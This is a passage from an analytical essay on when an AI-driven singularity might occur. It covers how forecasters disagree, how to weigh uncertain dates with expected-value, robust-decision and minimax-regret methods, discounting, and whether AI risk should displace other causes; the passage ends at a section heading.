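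These November revisions are not independent, because they rely heavily on one report about one company. Someone who accepts the low end of METR's wide range of estimates has little reason to revise their forecast.

### Why forecasters disagree

Some forecasts only appear to disagree, because they are about different events. Mowshowitz lists six kinds of date that people call "timelines", from the first system with some particular ability to the death of everyone on Earth. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that often go together: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will quickly transform the world. Even "intelligence explosion" has no fixed meaning. Cunningham and colleagues use it for capabilities that become infinite at a definite date, but the AI Futures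 Project, which predicts one for 2027 in a headline, does not use the term in that sense.

The wording of a survey question can shift forecasts by decades. Machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every occupation, yet the researchers surveyed in 2023 expected machines to reach the second milestone 69 years after the first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes such framing effects as significant and warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. Self-selection is stronger in open online surveys. Epoch AI describes one in which half the participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90 percent expected it by 2040.

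Forecasts also differ because they extend trends in different ways. From the same evidence, the AI Futures Project gets a superhuman AI researcher in February 2027 from its full model, in late 2027 by extending Anthropic's automation figures, and in mid-2028 by extending what staff say about their own productivity. The full model gives the earliest date because it includes the help each new AI gives in developing the next.

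Forecasting a date from a trend also requires knowing what level the trend must reach. METR's time horizons have doubled about every four months, but nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear whether any finite length would be enough. Kokotajlo cut his own requirement from three years to one in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) because a new model had impressed him.

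Choosing a different threshold can shift the forecast date by years. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of about three hours with 80 percent reliability. A month of full-time work is 5.7 doublings away, a year is 9.3, and a forty-year career is 14.7. If this task length doubles every four months, AI reaches a month in 2028, a year in 2029 and a career in 2031. If it doubles every seven months, as it used to, the dates are 2029, 2031 and 2034. Ord argues more generally that AI keeps mastering the latest benchmark, but nobody knows how many more benchmarks lie between it and general intelligence.

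Growth in computing power may also slow. Suppose a milestone needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, and efficiency triples each year. If computing power quadruples each year, AI reaches the milestone in 3.7 years. If computing power only doubles each year, it takes 5.1 years, and if computing power stops growing, 8.4 years. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect growth in both training compute and staff to slow. Ord adds that some of the early growth came from companies spending more and redirecting existing chip factories to AI, and that neither can continue indefinitely.

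Ord's July forecast depends partly on doubts about how AI could learn work that a computer can't score. For example, an AI learning to run a café by trial and error would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés first. If progress on work like this needs a new idea, the date depends on when someone has that idea, and no one can predict that from trends.

### From automation to acceleration

AI could become able to do AI research without a singularity following immediately, or at all. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI could automate from research that companies have automated, since regulation or slow adoption may keep people in their jobs. Even complete automation might not make progress accelerate.

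The researchers surveyed in 2023 were divided about that last step. The survey described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast within five years. About half of those asked gave this argument at least an even chance of being broadly correct.

In METR's pilot, participants also had to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median probability of a tripled pace then rose from 8 to 18 percent, while the experts' barely changed, from 20 to 20.5 percent. The two groups had therefore disagreed mostly about how soon AI would reach that level and much less about what would follow.

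The experts in the pilot gave a tripled pace only a 20 percent chance overall, but thought it more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. These estimates imply that they put the chance of the panel agreeing in time at roughly 40 percent or less.

This example of how the steps combine uses Clark's 60 percent chance of automation by the end of 2028, a middle figure invented for the example, and Davidson and Houlden's 60 percent chance of more than three years of progress in a single year once AI does all the research.

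| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|
| AI can do AI research without people by the end of 2028 | 60% |
| Companies hand the research over, and governments let them | 80% |
| More than three years of AI progress then happen in one year | 60% |
| All three | 29% |

Someone who thinks early automation is more likely than not can therefore still give less than a one-in-three chance that it happens and leads to this much acceleration. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of more than ten years of progress in one year, given automation, at 20 percent, which lowers the combined probability to about 10 percent. If the chance of automation by 2028 is only 25 percent, the two combined probabilities are 12 and 4 percent.

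The product covers only one route, automation by 2028, so the remaining 71 percent is not the chance that a singularity never happens. The product is also not the chance that the acceleration comes by 2028, because the fast year might start well after automation.

The steps may also be linked. If automation comes early, that may be because AI research is easier to improve than most people think, which would make acceleration more likely. Raising the last figure to 75 percent to reflect this gives a product of 36 percent. The 80 percent figure could be too high, since governments and companies might choose to slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

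### How much uncertainty past errors justify

Most twentieth-century forecasts were too early, and most from the past few years have been too late. In 2016, researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. Researchers moved that date to 2060 in 2022 and to 2047 in 2023. The Metaculus median for general AI moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

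Shorter-term forecasts have erred in the same direction. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of progress with earlier predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Todd also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

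Two cases show how large the errors could be. In a 2025 survey of experts cited by *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 30 percent or less. AI solved one in September 2026. In spring 2026, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have an 80 percent time horizon of 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

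Some forecasts expected faster progress than has occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo found in February 2026 that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. However, Lifland and colleagues now think reality is five months ahead of the scenario in how much AI speeds up AI research.

Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) calls Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the coming five years "frighteningly accurate". This is only a modest reason to take him seriously, because many people have made predictions about AI, and the ones who turned out right attract the most attention afterwards. His estimates also change a lot. Between the end of 2025 and April 2026, his median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028. A range only a few months wide is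 not credible when three months of news can shift the forecast by more than a year.

Old failures deserve less weight than recent ones. Good had no measurements of machine intelligence to extrapolate from, and Moravec could extrapolate only hardware trends. Today's forecasters can track how well AI does research tasks and how much of that work companies give it. They have been fairly accurate where the measure is clear and the date is close. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue. The population equation was also accurate for thirty years, so this kind of accuracy is poor evidence about the period just before a singularity.

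The record therefore supports a wide range of dates, though not all are equally likely. Recent forecasts have underestimated the speed of progress so often that the 20 percent chance the Forecasting Research Institute's experts implied for general intelligence by 2039 looks too low. The lack of a clear endpoint and the possible need for new ideas are reasons to keep some probability on much later dates. For full automation of AI research, it would be hard to defend giving less than a 10 percent chance to either the years before 2030 or the years after 2040.

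## What uncertain timing implies for acting now

People who have to decide what to do about a possible singularity don't need to settle when it will happen. They need to know how likely each date is, and how much a given action would help if that date turned out to be right. The expected-value rule combines the two:

value of acting now = sum over all dates of (chance of the date × difference the action would make if it came then)

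Planning for a single date ignores much of the probability, which is spread over other dates. *Broad Timelines*, by Ord, divides a forecast by Kokotajlo into US presidential terms. In that forecast, transformative AI has a 28 percent chance of arriving in the current term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after and 24 percent later than that. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of being wrong.

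### A near, a middle and a far date

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a charity can pay for either one more year of AI safety research or a programme that trains new researchers. Nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, so assume that each doubling of the total work adds the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra year of research then adds less as others do more. If the field will have done 1,000 researcher-years by a near date, 10,000 by a middle one and 50,000 by a far one, the extra year is worth 50, 5 or 1 units respectively. The training programme achieves nothing by the near date but a good deal by the later ones.

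| Date | Chance | Extra research: effect | Chance × effect | Training: effect | Chance × effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near (before 2030) | 10% | 50 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle (2030–2040) | 50% | 5 | 2.5 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Far (after 2040) | 40% | 1 | 0.4 | 20 | 8.0 |
| Total | 100% | | 7.9 | | 13.0 |

The near date has only a 10 percent chance but accounts for 63 percent of the expected value of the extra research, because the research would do about 15 times as much good if that date is right as it would on average if one of the others is. Any action that would do more than nine times as much good in the 10 percent case as in the average of the others gets most of its expected value from that case.

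Training is still the better choice. Research becomes better only if the probability of the near date rises above about 18 percent, assuming the other two dates stay equally likely relative to each other as they are now. The near date also matters less if the field grows slowly. With 3,000 researcher-years by the middle date and 5,000 by the far one, the near date accounts for only 29 percent of the research's value.

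Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, applied the same reasoning to estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that. Early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI, according to the median estimates. But work on the early case was 1.5 times as well targeted, and the later case would eventually receive ten times as much work. Multiplying the three numbers suggests that work on the early case is about 3.3 times as valuable as work on the later one.

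His second model assumes that work attracts more work, so a 1 percent boost today is still a 1 percent boost when AI arrives. The value of extra work then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was three times as much for the later problem, so work on the early case is worth 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, times as much as work on the later one. The true answer probably lies between the two models' results. The estimates varied so widely that the first model gives 0.12 when the lowest ones are combined and 153 when the highest are.

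The value of preventing a disaster also depends on what would happen afterwards. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) estimates the chance of a very good future, if AI does not take over, for three dates at which AI research might become fully automated. One researcher puts it at 21 percent for 2027, 27 percent for 2035 and 14 percent for 2045, and another at 4.4, 6.8 and 4.3 percent. An early date makes it easier for a few people to seize power, while a late one gives authoritarian governments more influence. On these figures, a reduction in takeover risk would have to be 1.3 to 1.5 times as large in the 2027 case as in the 2035 case to do the same good.

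Forethought concludes that people who can do safety research immediately should focus on early dates, and funders on dates closer to 2035, because large sums take time to spend well. Work on making the future better, assuming humans stay in control, may matter most if the date is later still. The two researchers say they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. Differences of 30 to 50 percent are too small to decide much when estimates of the other factors vary tenfold or more.

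### Reasons to act early and reasons to wait

The main reason to wait is that people see distant threats poorly. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, calls this nearsightedness. (An existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival or its long-term development.) Someone might spend ten years on one approach to AI safety, then find that it was the wrong approach or that other researchers would have done the work anyway. In 2014 Ord thought that specific research could be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. He also gave four reasons to start early:

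- Course setting: correcting a wrong direction helps more the sooner it happens.
- Self-improvement: people who learn a skill early can use it for longer.
- Growth: an hour spent recruiting people now might produce a hundred hours of work later.
- Serial depth: some research has to happen in stages, as a skyscraper's lower floors have to go up before the higher ones.

Ord advised spending the next decade mainly on the first three and leaving most specific research for later. That decade is over. The survey he relied on gave 2040 as the median date for human-level AI, and his own median for transformative AI is now 2038, so the expected date has hardly moved while the time left has fallen by more than half. By his reasoning, specific research should now get a larger share of the effort. Researchers can also see the problem better than in 2014, because they can test ideas on capable AI systems.

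Slow projects can still be worthwhile. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that transformative AI has a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so a book keeps about 80 percent of its value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for AI.

These calculations depend heavily on the forecast. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Broad timelines* gives full automation of AI research a 25 percent chance within two and a half years and 50 percent within five. On that forecast, a five-year project keeps only half its value. If it would otherwise be 1.5 times as good as a quick alternative, it is 1.2 times as good on Ord's numbers but only 0.75 times as good on the commenter's.

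The commenter also argues that work aimed at a near date usually remains useful if the date is late, while work aimed at a late date is less likely to help if the date is near. This is plausible for technical research but less so for politics. Ord points out that by 2035 other companies or countries may lead, and people who warned of an early date may have lost their credibility. In the LessWrong discussion of *Broad timelines*, another commenter objects that people can use a near date to excuse harm. According to this commenter, AI companies argue that powerful AI is coming soon anyway, so careful people should build it first.

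Even a project that AI overtakes may not be wasted. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that AI systems could continue unfinished safety research, and that without that earlier work people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. This argument applies to research plans that someone can write down, but it helps little with a government career in which reaching a senior post takes fifteen years.

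Funders face a similar choice, because invested money grows but may be useless if it is still unspent when the date comes. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) concluded that funders should together spend at least 5 percent of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35 percent. It estimated that they were spending 3 percent at most. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a different model, which never recommends more than 5 percent a year, even with an early date, but it acknowledges that the model is wrong. Both results are compatible with spending about 5 percent a year, so they disagree mostly about whether to spend much more.

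### Steps that nobody can take back

Waiting is worth more when a decision is irreversible. Suppose a company can release a powerful AI system now, with an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 60. The expected gain is 20. But if a year of testing would cost 10 and reveal the outcome, the company could test first and release the system only if it was safe. Its expected gain would then be half of 100, minus 10, or 40. The difference of 20 is the option value of waiting. It disappears if the tests reveal nothing, or if a rival releases a similar system in the meantime.

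Delay also has downsides for people alive now. Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without new medicine. Counting only existing people, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many of his models, the best course is to reach general AI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

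A rough calculation shows why the pause is brief. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. If superintelligence would let the survivors live for a very long time, another year of safety work is worth the wait only while it cuts the risk of catastrophe by roughly 0.75 percentage points. The result is very different if future generations count, because a catastrophe would prevent them from existing, while a few years' delay would hardly affect them.

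A government that waits may lose the option of slowing AI development, because it can't do so at short notice unless it already has inspectors, legal powers and agreements with other countries. Chan and colleagues argue that progress in an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking, so governments must prepare their responses in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. The first step they propose is requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research. This is a small burden, and the reports would be useful whatever the date turned out to be.

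*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the research organization RAND, suggests events that should make planners abandon their longer timelines, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research.

Both could happen soon. Two working weeks are 80 hours, which is at most 2.3 doublings beyond METR's time horizon for spring 2026. At the recent pace, AI would be able to complete tasks of that length with 50 percent reliability by early 2027. By August, AI was already doing 26 percent of Anthropic's research largely unsupervised. A government that began to prepare only after one of these events might have very little time left.

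Ord compares the problem to a volcano near a town. Experts disagree about whether it will erupt within a year or after a decade or more, so the mayor isn't justified in assuming the later date. The town needs an evacuation plan for this year and should also start building barriers that would take many years to finish.

### When nobody agrees on the probabilities

The expected-value rule requires probabilities, but forecasters' estimates of them differ by large factors. Forecasters also disagree about which model of AI progress to use and how to value the outcomes. Decision theorists call this kind of disagreement deep uncertainty.

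Robust decision making is a method for such cases. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe it as an alternative to planning around a best estimate of the future. Analysts propose a plan, test it by computer against a great many plausible futures, and look for the conditions under which it fails. They then revise the plan and test it again. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, says the aim is better decisions rather than better predictions.

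The growth models described earlier allow a small test of this kind. Suppose a government plans to pass a law limiting the pace of AI research once AI does all of it, and the law takes two years to come into force. The plan has to work in three possible futures:

- Progress becomes ten times as fast after 17 months (r = 1.39, λ = 1.40). The law comes too late.
- Progress becomes ten times as fast after 37 months (r = 1.39, λ = 0.6). The law comes in time.
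- Progress slows down (r = 0.8). The law was unnecessary.

The weakness is clear even without assigning probabilities. If the government passed the law now but kept it dormant until AI took over the research, the law could come into force within weeks and would work in the first two futures. In the third, its main drawback would be an unneeded restriction, which the government could lift.

Several writers recommend this approach for AI. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes generating thousands of scenarios instead of preparing for the one to three most likely. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that regulators be able to act early, expand their measures quickly and adapt them as conditions change. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United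 States seek to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and keep as many long-term options open as possible. RAND's forecasting report notes that military planners already prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is.

The method reduces the need for judgement but doesn't remove it. Planners still have to choose which futures to test and what counts as failure. If every plan fails in at least one of those futures, they also need a rule for choosing among the plans.

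### Minimax regret and precaution

One such rule, max-min, picks the plan whose worst outcome is best. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, says the rule's choices are often too conservative. The review also describes minimax regret, which economists have used to compare climate policies. Regret is the gap between what a plan achieves in some future and what the best available plan would have achieved there. Minimax regret picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

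The table applies it to three policies, with invented outcomes on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Policy | Near date | Middle date | Far date | Largest regret, comparing only the top two policies | Largest regret, comparing all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency controls now | 10 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Staged preparation | 4 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Long-term investment | 0 | 7 | 10 | | 10 |

If only the first two policies are available, emergency controls rank first. Their largest regret is 5, at the far date, where they score 2 and staged preparation scores 7. Adding long-term investment raises the best score at that date to 10, which increases the regret of emergency controls to 8. Staged preparation then ranks first, even though the added policy itself ranks last.

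A strategist could exploit this by adding a policy that nobody intends to adopt, so the table should contain only policies that the decision-maker could carry out. The choice of dates also matters, because leaving out the far date makes emergency controls beat both alternatives.

Minimax regret also treats every date in the table as equally important, however unlikely. With the earlier probabilities of 10, 50 and 40 percent, the expected scores are 4.3 for emergency controls, 7.2 for staged preparation and 7.5 for long-term investment. Emergency controls would have the highest expected score only if the near date had a probability of at least about 39 percent. Planners who can't agree on exact probabilities may still agree that this one is below 39 percent, which in this example would be enough to reject emergency controls.

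A precautionary approach gives priority to avoiding the worst outcome. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a proposed treaty linked to the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Signatories would halt work that brings superintelligence materially closer, on the grounds that nobody knows when further progress would produce it. Wrongly rejecting the treaty results in human extinction, while wrongly halting means that countries lose the benefits of advanced AI and may fall behind others that do not comply.

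Max-min clearly favours the treaty if extinction is possible without it and impossible with it. The first condition is easy to accept, but the second is harder because one country could secretly break the halt and cause extinction anyway. Both choices would then have the same worst outcome, so the case for the treaty would depend on how much it reduced the risk, and estimating that again requires probabilities.

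### Tiny probabilities and unknown effects

When the stakes are vast, the expected-value rule has the unwelcome consequence of favoring tiny chances of enormous payoffs over large, certain benefits. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. You don't believe him, but he can always promise enough to outweigh your doubt. Under the rule, a one-in-a-million-billion chance of saving 10²⁰ lives is worth 100,000 lives, so it beats saving 1,000 people for certain. Philosophers call a willingness to accept all such bets fanaticism.

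Concern about a singularity need not be fanatical, since a 10 percent chance of a near date is not tiny. However, one person may make only a tiny difference. If someone lowers the risk of human extinction by one in a billion, the expected gain is about eight lives counting only the 8.2 billion people now alive, or 10 million lives if 10¹⁶ future people also count. The second figure deserves much less trust, because relying on it makes the whole decision depend on a probability that nobody can measure. Governments and large companies, by contrast, could plausibly change the risk by whole percentage points.

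Ignoring all probabilities below some threshold would stop the mugger but cause other problems. Suppose 100 companies each run a one-in-two-million risk of catastrophe, and each ignores risks below one in a million. Together they create a risk of about one in 20,000 that none of them takes into account.

Another objection is that nobody can tell whether an action will help or harm. A safety researcher who joins an AI company might make its models safer, or might help it build dangerous ones sooner. If the work has a 60 percent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40 percent chance of doing 10 units of harm, its expected value is +2. If the chances are instead 45 percent for good and 55 percent for harm, the expected value is −1, and nobody can estimate such chances to within 15 points.

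This objection is strong against confident claims about the distant future. It is weaker against measures, such as reporting rules, that produce information or that people can reverse. It also applies to inaction, whose long-term effects are just as hard to predict.

### Discounting and the value of a risky future

Economists usually give less weight to later benefits. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a benefit 20 years away is worth 55 percent as much as the same benefit today. This slightly favours action whose benefits come sooner. A benefit two years away is worth 1.7 times as much as one 20 years away, while the effect of the extra research in the first example differed 50-fold between dates.

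Discounting matters far more for claims about the distant future. A benefit 1,000 years away shrinks by a factor of about 7 trillion, so arguments based on enormous numbers of future people fail. Many philosophers refuse to discount a benefit merely because it comes later, but they accept a discount for the chance that it never comes, which Cotton-Barratt calls the catastrophe rate. With a 0.5 percent annual chance of catastrophe, a benefit 20 years away keeps 90 percent of its value. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* explains that a low discount rate can also justify being a "patient philanthropist" who invests today to spend more later.

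Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that a high existential risk tends to weaken the case for treating its reduction as overwhelmingly important, although people often cite high risk in support of that case. Protecting the future from one threat is worth less if another will probably destroy it soon. If every century has the same value v and the same extinction risk R, then the expected value of humanity's future, given that it survives this century and counting this century, is v/R. That equals the value of five centuries at a risk of 20 percent and fifty centuries at 2 percent. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is therefore worth 0.05 centuries in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

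Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1 centuries in both cases, because the larger cut in risk exactly offsets the shorter future. Even removing this century's risk entirely is worth only one century.

The result changes if the danger is temporary, as the time of perils hypothesis holds. If the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every later one, surviving this century leads to a future worth 1,000 centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, or two percentage points, is then worth 20 centuries instead of 0.1. Superintelligence might cause such a fall in risk by preventing wars and pandemics, or it might keep the risk high by making new weapons cheap.

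Thorstad's argument therefore gives good reason to distrust claims of astronomical value that rest only on a high estimate of present danger. But reducing this century's risk still has large value even if later centuries are no safer. If the risk stays at 20 percent a century, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05 centuries, or five years, of everything people value in the world.

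## Whether a singularity should displace other concerns

Five years of everything people value is a great deal, but that doesn't mean everyone should drop their other work for AI. Aaronson made the clearest case for accepting that a singularity is possible and working on other things in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). He wrote that the prospect does not remove the need to deal with war, poverty, disease and climate change, and he gave five reasons for spending his own time elsewhere. Some of those reasons hold up much better today than others.

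### Aaronson's five reasons

Aaronson's first reason came from theoretical computer science, where researchers can often state a problem exactly but have no idea how to solve it, so they learn to look for an easier question that someone will have to answer first. He avoided P versus NP for this reason and thought human-level AI was in the same position. AI developers have since bypassed the easier questions by training networks that write research code without first explaining how human understanding works. The rule is still good advice, but in 2026 it favours working on AI. For example, how much a shortage of chips slows research is an easier question than when a singularity will come, and researchers know how to test it.

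Aaronson also argued that the further away a goal is, the more likely people are to discover that it was the wrong goal. Events since 2008 partly support him. A commenter on his essay hoped to make safe AI an exact problem by specifying how the goals of the first superhuman machine should relate to the goals of everyone alive. Such a specification is easiest for a machine that follows an explicit formula, and nobody can write down such a formula for today's models. But Aaronson's argument weakens as the goal gets closer, and many forecasters now expect AI to automate its own research within a few years.

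His third reason was comparative advantage. Others were already making the few points about the singularity that he thought worth making. He thought it was fine for a few people to devote their lives to the subject, as a few should to asteroid collisions, and that this left everyone else with less need to do so. There is much more useful work to do now, because researchers have capable systems to test and governments have laws to draft. Aaronson spent two years working on AI safety at OpenAI, starting in 2022.

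The fourth reason was the Doomsday Argument, which uses our place in history to estimate how long humanity will last. By a common estimate, about 117 billion people have been born so far. Suppose the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and you think these equally likely. If you were equally likely to be any of those people, your chance of being among the first 200 billion would be 100 percent with the smaller total and 0.1 percent with the larger. Since you are among them, the odds would then be 1,000 to 1 in favour of the smaller total.

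Aaronson knew the rebuttals to the Doomsday Argument and took from it only "a certain check on futurian optimism". He imagined civilizations growing exponentially until they destroy themselves, so that almost everyone who ever lives is alive near the end. Human history doesn't fit this picture well, because only about 7 percent of the people ever born are alive today. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, argued that the Doomsday Argument should make people take advanced technology more seriously, because small groups might use it to cause extinction. That seems right, since even if the argument works, it is a strange reason to leave the risk of extinction to others.

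Finally, Aaronson drew on his experience with AI. At 12 he tried to write a program that could pass for human in conversation, and got stuck on the part that had to understand the user's question. Language models now do that part well. His impression that AI had a long way to go still has some support when it comes to doing original research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI agents could invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test covered only one technique, so it is weak evidence of how long the gap will last.

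Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was confusing his ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far off. Astronomers know what it takes to make a star out of hydrogen, so they can be fairly sure that there is no clever shortcut. He argued that nobody understood AI that well, and that building it would feel very hard to anyone who didn't know how, however close it was.

If researchers are 90 percent likely to find AI baffling when it is a century away, and just as likely when it is five years away, their bafflement isn't evidence for either date over the other. The reply shows that "centuries away" doesn't follow from "very hard", but it gives no reason to expect AI soon, and Yudkowsky didn't say that it did.

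### Where the next dollar does most good

Even a firm early date would not show how much people should give up to prepare for it. The usual way to compare causes is to ask what one more dollar would achieve in each:

good done per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

Scale is the good done by solving 1 percent of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved by increasing resources by 1 percent. Neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases those resources.

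Neglectedness is the easiest of the three to estimate. The Climate Policy Initiative counted about $1.9 trillion of climate finance in 2023. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimated international aid for health at about $39 billion in 2025. Rough counts of charitable spending on AI safety in 2024 come to a little over $100 million.

| Cause | Yearly spending | Increase from an extra $1 million |
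|---|---|---|
| AI safety, charitable spending only | about $100 million | 1% |
| International aid for health | about $39 billion | 0.0026% |
| Climate finance | about $1.9 trillion | 0.00005% |

On these figures, AI safety is about 390 times as neglected as health aid. The true ratio is smaller, because the AI safety figure is old and leaves out spending by companies and governments. If total AI safety spending were $1 billion, the ratio would be 39. The health figure also leaves out what countries spend on their own hospitals, and much climate finance is ordinary commercial investment. Far more is spent on AI itself than on AI safety. Chan and colleagues report that AI companies are investing a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined.

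The evidence that spending works is much stronger for global health than for AI safety. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best programmes save a life for roughly $5,000, so $1 million saves about 200 lives. To match that, counting only people now alive, $1 million spent on AI safety would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by about one in 41 million. That is a small reduction, but nobody can measure whether a grant has achieved it, and some grants may increase the risk.

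The most important cause may not deserve all the funding, because the first dollars spent on a cause usually do more good than later ones. Suppose each doubling of spending on AI safety does five times as much good as each doubling of spending on health. The best way to split $60 billion is then $50 billion for AI safety and $10 billion for health, because at that point an extra dollar does equal good in either. Moving another $9 billion from health to AI safety would increase the AI safety budget by only 18 percent, which does as much good as about 1.2 doublings of health spending. But it would cut the health budget by 90 percent, which undoes about 3.3 doublings.

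This applies to society as a whole. One donor's gift is too small to change how much good the next dollar does, so a donor who trusts the estimates should give the whole gift to the best cause. Careers are different because skills don't transfer between causes as easily as money does. A malaria specialist may do far more good by staying in medicine, even if AI safety has a greater need for people.

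### The charge of distraction

Some critics say that talk of superintelligence does damage by distracting from the harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. *Big bang, low bar* replies to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) divide the charge that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms into two premises. The first is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that these effects distract from present harms.

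Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for either. They think ChatGPT explains the investment boom better than talk of doom does. They also note that in 2024 California's governor signed several laws on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. That example is weaker now, because California passed a transparency law for developers of the most advanced AI in 2025. We also can't tell from a few laws what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing biased and toxic text from training data might reduce present harms but do little about existential ones.

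Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract individuals from those harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 3,000 split equally between the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

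Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

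As intended, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, they should have lowered ratings of those harms. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's.

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second | Third |
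|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the increase of 0.18 is statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested, and it counts against the charge of distraction. The fall of 0.42 would have been a sign of distraction, but it narrowly misses significance and did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Participants in that experiment also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

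This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people care less about present harms, but poor evidence about budgets and laws. Participants could rate every risk highly, whereas a regulator with 100 inspectors that assigns 30 to study superintelligence has only 70 left for everything else. Reading five headlines is also different from being lobbied for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction and lists funding, expertise and the attention of regulators among the open questions. A better test would compare records of grants and legislative time from before and after interest in existential risk rose.

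### Normal technology and urgent preparation

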